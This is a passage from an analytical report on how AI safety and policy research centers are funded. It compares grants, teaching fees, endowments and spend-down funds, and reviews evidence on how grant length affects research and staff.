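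GovAI still relied on philanthropy after leaving its host university. Its funders in 2025 included Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, though it didn't publish how much each gave. The university could no longer block a willing donor, but GovAI also had no host that might pay salaries if its donors left.

### How Cambridge moved its centers into teaching

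CFI started with less money than Open Philanthropy later gave FHI, but its funding was promised for much longer. The Leverhulme Trust chose it as one of four new centers in a national competition, according to Trinity College, Cambridge's *Pioneering intelligent futures*. Its £10 million grant covered ten years. Cambridge shared the research with Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. Price describes ten research projects, most of which employed at least one postdoctoral researcher.

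CFI began teaching while it still had years of grant income left. Its first master's course, in AI ethics and society, started around 2020 and attracted lawyers, National Health Service staff and senior people from technology companies. By late 2023 CFI had also launched a master's course in the ethics of AI, data and algorithms, according to the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*.

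In November 2023 Cambridge brought CFI, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI together in a new Institute for Technology and Humanity, an "umbrella structure" within its School of Arts and Humanities. CSER then added its own master's course in global risk and resilience. At about the time Cambridge formed the institute, Oxford's philosophers decided to let the last FHI contracts run out.

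The institute later announced six new assistant professors, two for each center, who would all teach. Only some of the jobs are known to be permanent, so it is unclear whether this was a large move from grant-funded research jobs to ordinary university posts.

| Post | Center | How long it lasts | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant professor in the social science of AI | CFI | To retirement age, after five years' probation | Not stated; Cambridge justified the post by student demand |
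| Assistant professor in ethical design | CFI | Not stated | Not stated |
| Two assistant professors, advertised in 2024 | CSER | Four years | Not stated |
| Assistant professor in global risk and resilience, advertised for 2026 | CSER | Three years "in the first instance" | Funds from an unnamed source |
| Two assistant professors | Centre for Human-Inspired AI | Not stated | Not stated |
| Feinberg professorship | CSER | Permanent | An endowment |

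Lucius Caviola, whose job title matches the permanent CFI post, previously worked at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford. The other new CFI appointee, Dorian Peters, was already an associate director of the center in 2023. The Institute for Technology and Humanity named Charlotte Hammer and Alexandru Marcoci as the two new assistant professors at CSER. They probably hold the four-year posts advertised in 2024, although the announcement doesn't include their contract lengths.

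Cambridge must keep paying for the permanent post even if student numbers fall or an outside donor leaves. In the latest CSER notice, however, the university says only that funds are available for three years at first. The money could come from a gift, an outside grant or the university's own budget while it waits to see whether the new course succeeds. A successful course could lead to a permanent job, but the person hired in 2026 can count on a salary only until 2029.

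### How fees can replace a grant

Tuition fees can pay for a teaching post year after year without a donor. If a university passes £10,000 of each master's student's fee to a center, and an assistant professor costs £80,000 a year, eight students pay for one post and 40 pay for five. The center would need 100 students every year to replace an annual grant of £1 million. The Cambridge centers have not published their enrollment or their share of the fees, so an outsider can't tell how close they are to replacing a grant this way.

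The money also buys less research than a grant of the same size. If assistant professors spend an illustrative 40 percent of the week on teaching and administration, five of them do as much research as three full-time researchers. Researchers at FHI didn't have to teach, but the new assistant professor in the CSER notice will design and teach courses, supervise and examine students, help with admissions and administration, and still be expected to publish research of international importance.

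Fees are best suited to paying lecturers, so they don't fund the postdoctoral researchers on CFI's projects. To pay for those jobs, the lecturers must win new research grants, and CSER's 2024 notice listed this among the duties. Outside funders will therefore still decide much of what gets done, even if the university covers the lecturers' salaries.

Teaching also affects the choice of subject. A center funded by fees needs people who can teach a course that students want to take, while one with a research grant can hire a specialist in an obscure problem and drop the topic three years later. CSER left its latest post fairly open and was willing to consider candidates who would bring a new subject. But a permanent lecturer may shape the center's work for 30 years, long after the questions that seemed urgent at hiring have changed.

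Bostrom objected to this way of hiring at Oxford. He described a faculty that appoints someone to teach ancient philosophy and, when that person retires 40 years later, appoints another. FHI wanted to move from one neglected topic to the next, and its short contracts made that possible. But they also left the university with no long-term commitment to FHI's staff and no students whose courses would suffer if FHI closed.

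Grants can distort research too. FHI's work for the reinsurer Amlin brought in £0.9 million, but Sandberg calls it "not a natural fit" with the institute's interests. A lecturer who teaches AI ethics for part of the week may have more freedom in the rest of it than a researcher whose whole salary depends on a project someone else chose. Centers with generous general support, such as FHI after 2018, lose the most by moving into teaching, because their researchers could have spent that time on almost anything.

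### After the Leverhulme grant

The ten-year Leverhulme grant ended in October 2026, if counted from CFI's launch in October 2016. Neither the Trust nor the university appears to have announced an extension or a replacement of similar size. An extension would be unusual for the Trust, though Cambridge may have permission to spend money left over from earlier years. *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, an undated University of Cambridge appeal, asks philanthropists and companies to support CFI and doesn't mention a successor to the grant.

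CFI may have replaced part of the money with fees, smaller research grants and gifts, but no public budget shows how many of the grant-funded researchers have kept their jobs.

A university could at least consider replacing CFI's grant, which provided £1 million a year, some of it for partners elsewhere. CSET has received an average of $15 million a year. With the same invented fees, and at $1.30 to the pound, it would need more than 1,100 master's students to replace that income. Georgetown could move a few CSET researchers into teaching posts, but it could hardly pay for the whole center through teaching.

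CFI also had plenty of time. It started its first course about four years into its grant, and the university created the new institute three years later. A center that waits until the last year of its grant to propose a course would probably run out of money before any fees arrive, because the university must first approve the course and the center must then recruit students.

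## Would an endowment protect a center, and what would it cost?

A center with a large enough endowment could survive its main funder's departure without finding another donor or teaching 1,100 master's students. But a center as large as CSET would need $300 million to $375 million, and no AI safety or policy center appears to have an endowment of that size. An endowment also wouldn't remove the host university's power over hiring. A spend-down fund costs much less and gives a center most of the same protection for ten or twenty years.

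### The price of a permanent budget

The capital a center needs is its yearly budget divided by the payout rate:

capital = yearly budget ÷ payout rate

CSET's grants averaged about $15 million a year from 2019 to 2025. Providing the same income would require an endowment of $375 million at a 4 percent annual payout ($15 million ÷ 0.04), or $300 million at 5 percent. CHAI's second five-year grant provided $2.4 million a year, which would require an endowment of $60 million at 4 percent or $48 million at 5 percent.

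The higher figure for CSET is more than three and a half times what Open Philanthropy committed to the center in its first seven years. CHAI would be much easier to endow, since its endowment would cost close to the $55 million Open Philanthropy spent on launching CSET.

A fund may not be able to keep paying out 5 percent a year, although choosing that rate seems to save $75 million on CSET. The *2025 NACUBO-Commonfund Study of Endowments* surveyed 657 colleges, universities and related foundations, which spent an average of 4.9 percent of their endowments in the year to June 2025. Their investments had returned an average of 6.6 percent a year over 25 years, while American consumer prices rose by about 2.5 percent a year. The real return was therefore about 4 percent a year, so a 5 percent payout would slowly have used up the capital.

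Universities can spend more than their investments earn because donors keep giving them money. The institutions in the survey withdrew $33.4 billion that year and received nearly $14 billion in new gifts. A center funded by a single gift doesn't have that added income. If it invested $300 million at 4 percent above inflation and spent $15 million a year in today's money, the fund would run out after about 41 years.

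### The price of ten or twenty years

If the center may use up the capital, the annuity formula gives the price:

capital = yearly budget × (1 − (1 + r)^(−n)) ÷ r

Here r is the yearly return above inflation and n is the number of years. If r is 4 percent, the center needs 8.11 times its yearly budget to cover ten years of spending and 13.59 times to cover twenty.

| Yearly budget | Ten-year fund | Twenty-year fund | Endowment at 5 percent | Endowment at 4 percent |
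|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 million | $122 million | $204 million | $300 million | $375 million |
| $2.4 million | $19 million | $33 million | $48 million | $60 million |

These prices are for a center that draws its money at the end of each year. If it draws the money at the start, a spend-down fund costs 4 percent more.

Funders already make grants this large. Coefficient Giving gave Resolution $160 million in 2026, enough to fund a center of CSET's size for about 14 years if the recipient could invest it on these terms.

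A ten-year fund for CSET costs $253 million less than an endowment at 4 percent. If the donor invested that difference at the same real return, it would have $375 million in today's money after ten years, exactly enough to endow the center then. A donor that is sure it will want to support CSET forever therefore saves nothing by waiting, but waiting lets a donor change its mind in year ten.

### Inflation, market falls and fees

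If a fund paid a flat $15 million a year and inflation were 3 percent, the payment would buy only 55 percent as much after 20 years. To keep up with inflation, the holder has to reinvest part of the return. With a 4 percent payout, it would need to earn at least 7 percent a year. According to NACUBO and Commonfund, many endowments aim for inflation plus 5 percent.

Returns also vary from year to year. In the same survey, the average three-year return was 3.4 percent a year up to June 2024 but 10 percent up to June 2025. The average jumped because it no longer included the year to June 2022, when, judging by these figures, the average endowment lost about 8 percent.

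If a $375 million endowment loses a quarter of its value and doesn't recover, its 4 percent payout falls from $15 million to $11.25 million. Many universities phase in such cuts by basing the payout on the fund's average value over several years. With a three-year average, the center would get $13.75 million in the first year, $12.5 million in the second and $11.25 million in the third. It would still have to shrink, but it would have time to do so by not replacing people who leave.

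An early loss damages a spend-down fund more than a late one, because the center keeps withdrawing money that could have earned back some of the loss. If the $122 million fund lost a quarter of its value in the first year, it would last a little under seven years instead of ten. The same loss in the ninth year would cost the center only about half of its final year's budget. The holder could avoid most of this risk by buying inflation-linked government bonds that mature as the center needs the money. If these paid 2 percent above inflation, the ten-year fund would cost $135 million. The extra $13 million seems worth paying for a center that relies on the fund when it hires people.

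Universities may also charge a fee for managing an endowment. If the host took half a percent of the capital each year out of a 4 percent payout, the center would receive 3.5 percent, and the endowment needed to fund a $15 million annual budget would rise to $429 million. A donor should therefore ask about fees before settling on a sum.

The host bears some costs even if it charges nothing. The University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Research Centres Briefing* (2026) warned academics that, on the terms of earlier rounds, the Leverhulme Trust would pay for someone to cover up to a third of a centre director's teaching, and only for three years. Directors would need much more time than that throughout a centre's ten years. An endowment that pays for researchers but not for the professors who lead them would leave the host with the same kind of cost permanently.

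### AI centers with endowed money

Universities have endowments for work on AI, but the publicly known ones mostly pay for professorships and fellowships, not whole centers. Announcements can be vague about whether the university will invest a gift or spend it.

| Donor and recipient | Sum | Endowment or spent |
|---|---|---|
| K&L Gates, Carnegie Mellon | $10 million | Endowment |
| Carl Feinberg, Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge | Several million dollars | Endowment for one professorship |
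| Cosmos Institute, Human-Centered AI Lab at Oxford | Not public | Endowed professorship; the lab's other support is apparently not endowed |
| Dieter Schwarz Foundation, Oxford Internet Institute | Not stated | Endowed professorships |
| Stephen Schwarzman, humanities center at Oxford | £185 million | Spent at least partly on a building; no endowed share announced |
| Kavli Foundation, ethics center at Berkeley | Not stated | Not stated |
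| Leverhulme Trust, Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge | £10 million | Spent over ten years |

The clearest example is at Carnegie Mellon, where the law firm K&L Gates paid for an endowment on ethics and computing. Carnegie Mellon University's *K&L Gates, CMU Create $10 Million Endowment To Study Ethical Issues* (2016) lists two endowed chairs, three doctoral fellowships, an international conference every two years, a scholarship fund and an annual prize for undergraduates. At payout rates of 4 to 5 percent, $10 million provides $400,000 to $500,000 a year. That probably doesn't cover two professors' full salaries and everything else, so the university presumably pays part of the cost. The gift secures work on ethics and computing at Carnegie Mellon, but it could not fund a center like CHAI, let alone CSET.

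The Schwarzman gift is much larger, but it was for more than Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. Stephen Schwarzman, who co-founded the investment firm Blackstone, first gave £150 million. The University of Oxford's *University announces unprecedented investment in the Humanities* said the money would create a humanities center with a concert hall and a library, which would also house the new institute. The university planned to raise more money for both the building and its programs. The Schwarzman Centre now puts the two donations at £185 million. If Oxford had invested all of that, a 4 percent payout would provide £7.4 million a year, but neither the university nor the institute has published how much went to the institute or whether any of it is endowed.

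The institute did get some jobs that appear durable. University of Oxford's *Inaugural academic team appointed to Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI* named a director, two associate professors who also became fellows of Oxford colleges, two postdocs and two doctoral students. One of the postdocs came from FHI. The institute belonged to the same philosophy faculty as FHI and hired this team in 2020, the year the faculty froze FHI's hiring. So the faculty was willing to take on AI researchers, at least when they came with a gift that the whole university wanted.

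The institute later gained the Human-Centered AI Lab. The lab's founding donor, the Cosmos Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI and human flourishing, also endowed the McCord Professorship of Philosophy and AI. In the University of Oxford's *Launch of new Human-Centered AI Lab*, the nonprofit's founder mentions this endowment separately from the "founding support" for the lab. If the lab's money ran out, the professor would still have a job. According to the University of Oxford, the Dieter Schwarz Foundation also described its support for AI research at the Oxford Internet Institute as endowing professorships.

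*Stuart Russell Has Been Selected As Inaugural Director of Kavli Center* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2021) announced that the director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) would also run Berkeley's Kavli Center for Ethics, Science, and the Public from January 2022. CHAI would be the new center's partner for AI, one of its three initial subjects. The Kavli Foundation's *Introducing The Kavli Centers for Ethics, Science, and the Public* promised a "sustained" effort but did not say how much money it would provide or for how long. There is no sign that the Kavli money covers CHAI's ordinary costs, so it should not be counted as an endowment for CHAI.

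The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence received a £10 million grant, which it was meant to spend over ten years. Trinity College, Cambridge called the money a grant, but some encyclopedia pages list it as an endowment. The distinction matters to the centre's staff. Under the terms for a later round of Leverhulme centres, as reported by the Oxford Faculty of Law, at least three-quarters of the money had to pay for research staff. The grant provided £1 million a year but had an end date, while an endowment of £10 million would provide about £400,000 a year indefinitely.

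### What an endowment would protect

An endowment lets a center offer as many jobs with no end date as the payout can fund, without asking the university to guarantee funding for years that no grant covers.

An endowment also protects a center if its donor's opinions change. An endowed center in one of the fields that Good Ventures left in 2024 would have kept its income. Donors may want that protection too. Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, by Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson, who study how society should prepare for advanced AI, considers the risk that a donor's values will drift over a long period of saving. It also considers handing the money irrevocably to an independent foundation with a fixed constitution. An endowment at a university similarly commits a donor's money to a single center.

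With an endowment, the center would also no longer have to win renewals. If talks need to start six to eight months before the money runs out, the director of a center on five-year grants spends at least a tenth of each grant period negotiating the next grant. An endowed center would still write reports for its donor and host, but its existence wouldn't depend on them.

An endowment would not have saved FHI. If Oxford had held one for it, the faculty could still have frozen hiring and let the income accumulate. A university can't simply spend restricted income on something else, so Oxford might eventually have compromised out of embarrassment over the unspent money, but that could have taken years.

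A donor could reduce this risk by putting the capital in a separate trust, which would pay the university each year and could keep funding the center if it moved to a new host. Such a trust would have let GovAI, for example, keep its income when it left Oxford. But a university may hesitate to create permanent posts if the trust can move the funding elsewhere.

### What the donor gives up

A funder corrects a center mainly at renewal, when it can ask for a new plan, offer less money or stop paying. After endowing the center, it can only try to persuade the host to act. A bad director can do damage for decades if the host doesn't care, and a mediocre center may be worse, because it never does anything bad enough to make anyone intervene. Donors can require outside reviews in the gift agreement, much as the Leverhulme Trust requires reviews partway through a grant. But a review is easy to ignore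 when no money depends on it, so the agreement would have to let someone redirect the endowment's income after a bad review.

An endowment also uses money that could fund other centers. Endowing CSET would cost $253 million more than funding it for ten years, and that difference would pay for two more centers of the same size for ten years each. In a young field, one of them might turn out to be much better than CSET.

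A donor who endows a center gives up the chance to put the money to a better use later, which is a loss even if the donor has no other center in mind now. *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* argues that people with shares in AI companies should give to AI safety soon. A commenter who weighed that advice against the benefits of waiting used made-up numbers to illustrate the value of flexibility. The commenter would value $1.70 tied to today's favorite project a year from now at only $1.40 of unrestricted money, because a better use might appear in the meantime. On those numbers, tying up money for a year lowers its value by about 18 percent. An endowment ties it up permanently, although a broad statement of purpose would reduce the loss.

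Restricting an endowment to a narrow purpose is a serious problem in AI because the research changes quickly. CHAI started before anything like today's large language models existed, and CSET chose new priorities in 2026. An endowment for "AI policy" could have supported work on new topics after such changes, but a chair in the safety of one particular kind of system might have been tied to an outdated subject.

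A center's mission can also drift without anyone deciding to change it. After the founders retire, their successors will hire people who do respectable work on whatever their university department values. A main funder that still held the money might object, but with an endowment, the host decides whether the new work still fits the purpose.

### Changing an endowment's purpose

If the purpose does become obsolete, the university can't choose a better one on its own. Almost every American state has adopted the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act, as has the District of Columbia, where Georgetown is. Under this law, a university can change a restriction if the donor agrees in writing. Otherwise, it generally has to go to court. The court can change the purpose only if it has become unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve or wasteful, and the new purpose must be consistent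 with the charitable aims in the gift document. The state's attorney general can take part in the case. The process is easier for small, old funds, but an endowment that supports a whole center would be far too large to qualify.

A purpose does not meet this test just because another would be more useful. Suppose a donor endows research on how to make chatbots refuse dangerous requests, and engineers later solve most of the problem. As long as the university can find someone to study what remains, a judge could reasonably decide that the work still has some value and not step in, even though the donor would probably consider it a waste.

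Under a similar principle in English law, a court or the Charity Commission, which regulates charities, can redirect a gift whose purpose no longer makes effective use of the money, but must consider the spirit of the original gift. English law also distinguishes permanent endowments, whose capital must normally be kept, from expendable ones, whose capital the trustees may decide to spend.

A donor can avoid much of the trouble by writing the agreement well. It could define the purpose as reducing the risks of advanced AI, without specifying a method, and name another charity to receive the capital if the host closes the center. An expendable endowment would also let the trustees spend faster in an emergency. The donor should settle who can enforce these terms, because in the United States the attorney general usually does so and a donor may have no right to sue.

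### If advanced AI comes soon

An endowment is designed to spend slowly. After ten years of paying out $15 million a year, a successful $375 million endowment would have spent $150 million and still hold $375 million, in today's money. If artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, arrived in that tenth year, most of the donor's money would not have been spent on preparing for it.

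Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a tool to calculate how fast funders should spend. They tentatively concluded that funders as a group should spend at least 5 percent of their capital a year on reducing risks from AGI, and up to 35 percent in some cases. Funders were spending at most 3 percent at the time. The best schedule usually did 5 to 15 percent better than spending only the interest, which is roughly what an endowment does. That gain is modest, so their results don't suggest that spending only the interest would be a disaster.

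*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses another model and recommends much slower spending. It says funders who expect AGI in about ten years should spend 5 percent a year for the first decade, then 1 to 2 percent a year if AGI still hasn't come. Even on that short timeline, they would spend no faster than an ordinary endowment does. If AGI is more likely a century away, the recommendation is to spend nothing for the first 50 years. The page calls this a toy model and warns that more money can't instantly produce more research. Both models cover all the money available to the field, so even a high overall spending rate could leave room for one endowed center.

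By 2026 the dispute was about how much donors should spend over the next three years. MacAskill argued that AGI shouldn't be a deadline for spending. He expects investments to grow perhaps tenfold to a hundredfold, and thinks philanthropists should spend most of their money during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. They could then hire AI workers in place of scarce human researchers. In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, first published in the newsletter of the funding platform Manifund, Carol N (2026) reported that he would have a large donor give about 5 percent of its philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N preferred 30 to 50 percent.

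Carol N's main argument is that many future donors already own shares in AI companies. A donor who gives $1 billion now might provide half of the year's funding. If the donor waits until that money has grown to $10 billion, other donors' money will have grown too, and the $10 billion may be only 1 percent of a trillion-dollar total. New organizations also need years to learn their work and earn trust. *We need unhobbled donors* makes the same point about credibility with policymakers and AI companies, which donors can't quickly buy later. MacAskill himself worries that philanthropy may depend on learning from real-world experience, which even a huge amount of AI labor could not speed up.

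Neither Carol N nor MacAskill has much reason to want a conventional endowment. Carol N would spend much more than 5 percent a year. MacAskill would save, but he wants to be able to spend a lot quickly on whatever turns out to matter, and an endowment commits the money to one center and pays it out in small, steady amounts. A permanent center would suit a future where AGI takes several decades and researchers still need a stable place to work.

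The possibility of longer timelines is therefore mainly a reason to keep money in reserve. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, and a field that had spent everything by 2030 would be short of money if it took until 2050. But the donor can hold the reserve itself and choose the best center in 2040. It needs to endow a center now only if the center can't hire good people without a promise of permanent funding, or if the donor doesn't trust itself to pay later.

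The value of each fund depends on when advanced AI arrives. Suppose that each year there is a fixed chance that a center's work permanently stops being useful, because advanced AI has either made it unnecessary or arrived too soon for it to help. The table shows how much useful work each fund would be expected to buy for a center with a $15 million budget, discounted to the start at the same 4 percent real return.

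| Yearly chance that the work stops being useful | Ten-year fund of $122 million | Twenty-year fund of $204 million | Endowment of $375 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | $110 million | $170 million | $245 million |
| 5 percent | $94 million | $132 million | $158 million |
| 10 percent | $74 million | $91 million | $96 million |

The endowment costs $253 million more than the ten-year fund. That extra money buys only about $23 million of additional useful work if the chance is 10 percent a year, and $135 million if it is 2 percent.

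The calculation treats leftover money as worthless. If a well-written agreement sent the capital to another charity, the endowment would look much better. The calculation also assumes that advanced AI makes the center's work less useful, which may be wrong for policy research. Governments could need CSET's advice more after AGI than before it. In that case an endowment might preserve the center they needed, although it would still pay the center too slowly if the work suddenly became urgent.

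The choice also depends on what other donors will do. If AI fortunes bring in as much new money as Carol N expects, a good center should find a new funder in ten years, and an endowment would be a waste. If those donors prefer other causes, or lose their fortunes as FTX's founder did, an endowed center could be one of the few still operating.

An unsure donor could endow only part of a center. If five senior posts at CSET cost $200,000 a year each, endowing them at 4 percent would take $25 million. A ten-year fund for the remaining $14 million of the budget would cost about $114 million. The total of $139 million is only $17 million more than a ten-year fund for the whole center, and in year eleven five people would still have secure jobs and could look for new money.

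## How does the length of funding affect research and staff?

Paying $122 million upfront for ten years of CSET, or far more for an endowment, makes sense only if a long commitment improves the center's research or helps it keep good people. When it recommended CHAI's founding grant in 2016, Open Philanthropy, the center's main funder, thought long-term support would probably make it easier for Stuart Russell to recruit. In 2021, when CSET announced its new grants, its director, Dewey Murdick, said the center's funding let researchers pursue the most important topics "without being wedded to short-term project deliverables". He called this model unique among think tanks.

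Both had an interest in saying so, because Open Philanthropy was explaining a grant it had decided to make and Murdick was praising a funder that had just promised another $42 million. Their claims also differed, since a long grant may help with recruitment even if the funder picks every topic, and a one-year grant can still let the center choose all its topics.

Economists have tested similar claims, mostly in American biomedical research, where thousands of laboratories depend on grants and public records list each grant's start and end dates.

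### Long funding and risky research

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, to pay for three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and urged him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put almost all his effort into the third. Within four years he had strong evidence that it worked, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work. He later wrote that his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if the results had not come in time.

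Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) tell this story in *Incentives and Creativity* because they suspect that most scientists would have taken the reviewers' advice. Manso had built a mathematical model of the choice between repeating an approach that works and exploring one that probably won't. Suppose the familiar project has an 80 percent chance of showing results within three years and the novel one has a 20 percent chance. If the funder cuts off anyone without results by then, the researcher will choose the familiar project, even if the novel one would be worth a hundred times as much.

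The funder can change this choice by promising to tolerate early failure and keeping that promise even when it would rather stop paying. But it must also reward long-run success, because otherwise the researcher could do very little for years. The model therefore supports long funding with a serious review at the end, rather than indefinite funding.

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private nonprofit, used a similar design. It typically appointed scientists for five years and let them abandon a failing line of work without asking permission. Scientists whose appointments it didn't renew got two more years of support while they looked for other funding. The typical NIH grant at the time lasted three years, paid for a specific project and stopped at once if the NIH didn't renew it.

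HHMI's first review was also lenient in practice. HHMI ended 15.5 percent of appointments at the first review and 28 percent at the second. A scientist's publications in the previous term clearly affected the odds of renewal only at the second review.

Azoulay and his co-authors compared 69 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 348 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who relied mainly on the NIH for funding. They used past publications, NIH funding, type of laboratory and other characteristics to estimate each scientist's chance of getting an HHMI appointment. They then gave the most weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI appointees, and compared how each group's output changed after the appointments.

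By the study's preferred estimates, an HHMI appointment increased a scientist's number of papers by 39 percent, the number among the most-cited 5 percent by 55 percent, and the number among the top 1 percent by 97 percent. HHMI scientists also changed topics more and failed more often, publishing about a third more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment.

The result is more convincing because HHMI's scientists also had more flops. If HHMI had simply picked the best scientists, they should have had more hits without more flops. But its judges may have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new, and the statistical matching can't rule that out. HHMI's scientists were also an elite, so the same terms might do less for an average researcher.

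The two groups produced similar numbers of papers for about three years after the appointments, and HHMI's scientists began to produce more only after four or five years. Open Philanthropy made its large renewal grants to CHAI after four years and five months and to CSET after two years and seven months. If the centers' research had developed at the same pace, Open Philanthropy would have had to decide on the renewals before it could see most of the benefits of the long commitment.

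But CSET works much faster than biologists do. It published more than 120 reports in its first two and a half years, nearly one a week. A funder can judge a policy brief within months, so the four-year delay probably applies better to CHAI's more basic research.

### Length, size and freedom

HHMI's scientists had longer funding than their peers, but also more money, more freedom and better feedback. Any of these advantages could explain part of their success, and researchers can rarely separate their effects by studying ordinary grants. Per dollar, HHMI's scientists published no more papers than NIH-funded scientists.

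*Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) examined 222,041 grants to large American research universities. Grants longer than six years were very rare, and each additional year came with about $500,000 more on average. Myers and Tham therefore asked a representative sample of professors to imagine a grant of up to $2 million lasting up to ten years. The professors could spend the money on any project, and the grants differed only in amount and length, which were set at random.

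Longer grants made all professors less concerned with speed, but made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. Larger grants made professors more likely to expand existing projects, while smaller grants made them more likely to try something less related to their current work. But changing a grant's size or length by 15 to 30 percent changed the chance that a professor would choose a given strategy by only one or two percentage points.

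Myers and Tham also measured how much money professors would give up for more time. They described the value of a grant with this formula:

value = α × A^γ × D^(1−γ)

Here A is the amount of money, D is the number of years and α adjusts the scale for each researcher. The estimate of γ was about 0.8, so a 1 percent increase in money was worth four times as much as a 1 percent increase in time (0.8 ÷ 0.2). The average professor would give up only about $50,000 to extend a grant by a year. Under the formula, an extra year is worth a quarter of one year's funding, which is $50,000 on a grant that pays $200,000 a year.

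This is the best evidence against paying much for length, but the experiment tested a narrower question than the one a center faces. The extra year brought no extra money, only more time to spend the same sum. If a funder extends an $11 million annual commitment to CSET from five years to six, CSET gets another $11 million. Many professors also have a university salary whatever happens to a grant, whereas an analyst at a think tank may lose the whole job. Finally, the money in the experiment was imaginary, and professors may act differently with real money.

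The result for tenured professors suggests that a long grant to a center does little for its researchers unless the center also gives them long contracts. FHI had a large grant meant to last for years, but it usually hired people for two or three years at a time. Those researchers had plenty of freedom but also had to think about their next job.

*The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) describes a study of European Research Council grants by Veugelers and colleagues. Early-career scientists who won grants were more likely to do risky research than those who applied without success, but there was no such effect among advanced researchers. This is nearly the reverse of what Myers and Tham found. However, Veugelers and colleagues compared winning a grant with not winning one, so their result combines the effects of money, time and prestige. A young scientist may get from the grant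 some of the security that an older one gets from tenure.

Some indirect evidence suggests that freedom to choose projects matters apart from the length of funding. HHMI's scientists could still apply to the NIH, and Azoulay and colleagues found that NIH reviewers scored their proposals worse than the comparison group's. Perhaps the HHMI scientists put less effort into applications they didn't need. But they were also producing more of the world's most-cited papers, which suggests that people who review one project at a time undervalue exploratory work. A ten-year grant for a fixed list of projects would have the same problem.

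### What happens to staff when a grant lapses

HHMI also provides some evidence that long-term support helps with recruitment. Its 73 appointees from those three years trained 83 young scientists who later won early-career prizes, an average of 1.1 each. The 393 prize winners in the original comparison group trained 90, an average of 0.2 each. Azoulay and his co-authors think talented students and postdocs may have sought out HHMI's laboratories because they wanted to explore. The students and postdocs may also have wanted a famous supervisor, which a new AI center can't offer just by having a long grant.

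The best evidence on keeping staff comes from short interruptions in grant funding. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) studied the R01, the NIH's standard research grant. R01s usually lasted four or five years during the period they studied, so CHAI's five-year founding grant was about as long as an ordinary federal one. They looked only at grants that the NIH eventually renewed. More than 20 percent of these had a funding gap of over 30 days, because Congress passed the budget late or the review took too long. Among the grants with these gaps, the median gap was 88 days.

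Researchers linked university payroll data to confidential tax and census records and followed about 4,200 people in 600 laboratories that had a single R01. They compared people in laboratories whose grant lapsed with people in laboratories whose grant continued, before and after the renewal date. The table shows how much a gap increased the share of people with no recorded earnings in the United States over the next five years.

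| Group | Increase, in percentage points | Rough 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in single-grant laboratories | 3.0 | 0.7 to 5.3 |
| Postdocs and graduate students | 6.1 | 1.5 to 10.7 |
| Technicians, staff scientists and others | 2.6 | −0.2 to 5.5 |
| Professors | 0.3 | −2.7 to 3.3 |
| Everyone in laboratories with several grants | −0.9 | −2.6 to 0.8 |

Without a gap in funding, the share of people without American earnings rose by about eight percentage points over the same period, so the gap made the increase nearly 40 percent larger. About half of the additional people without American earnings had left the country, and most were publishing less. People who kept working in the United States earned 20 percent less if their grants had lapsed.

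The two groups of laboratories were similar before the gap. If anything, the ones that lost funding had been publishing more, which makes it less likely that they were worse laboratories. The ranges in the table are wide, though, so the true effect on postdocs and students could be much smaller or larger than six points.

Funding gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones. One reason may be that people leave before the money runs out. One laboratory head told Tham and colleagues that a technician had already started another job by the time the grant came through. A union contract required another to warn staff six months in advance if their funding wasn't secure. Universities sometimes offered money to cover a gap, but the laboratory heads said it was usually too little to keep people.

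CHAI's students, postdocs and staff face much the same risk as the people in these laboratories. Open Philanthropy renewed the center's grant in 2021 without a gap in its commitment. That renewal ran out in January 2026, and CHAI would be at greater risk if the next grant arrived a few months late, unless it had savings or other donors.

Longer grants mean fewer renewals, and so fewer chances for a gap in funding. Suppose that a center always wins renewal but has a 20 percent chance of a gap each time, as NIH laboratories did. Over 20 years, a center on two-year grants would need nine renewals and have an 87 percent chance of at least one gap. With five-year grants, it would need three renewals and the chance would be 49 percent. With ten-year grants, it would need one renewal and the chance would be 20 percent. Private funders may be more punctual than the NIH, but longer grants would still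 make a gap less likely.

A second grant may protect staff better than a longer one. In laboratories with several R01 grants, a gap in one had no measurable effect on anyone's employment or earnings, because the head of the laboratory could pay staff from another. Two five-year grants that end in different years could therefore be safer for a center than one ten-year grant of the same total value, at least until the second one ends.

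### Recent cuts in American science

Newer surveys cover much larger disruptions, because the United States government delayed and canceled many research grants in 2025. *The Early Career Astrobiology Workforce Under Strain: Survey Evidence from 2025-2026* (2026), a survey of scientists who study the possibility of life beyond Earth, found that 68.6 percent of early-career respondents thought delayed or canceled government funding was affecting their careers. Every respondent in its "junior scientist" group reported some effect.

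*Existential dread* (2026) collected accounts of similar problems from physics students and faculty. One associate professor had two awards suspended in March 2025, and an undergraduate reported that summer research programs had been canceled. A graduate student or postdoc said their laboratory couldn't always afford to replace broken instruments quickly.

These surveys show that funding trouble quickly affects the youngest people, but they recorded feelings and expectations, not whether anyone left. Worried people may also have been more likely to respond. Researchers at one struggling AI center may be able to move to another, an option scientists don't have when their whole field loses money.

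### What five years of general support did for nonprofits

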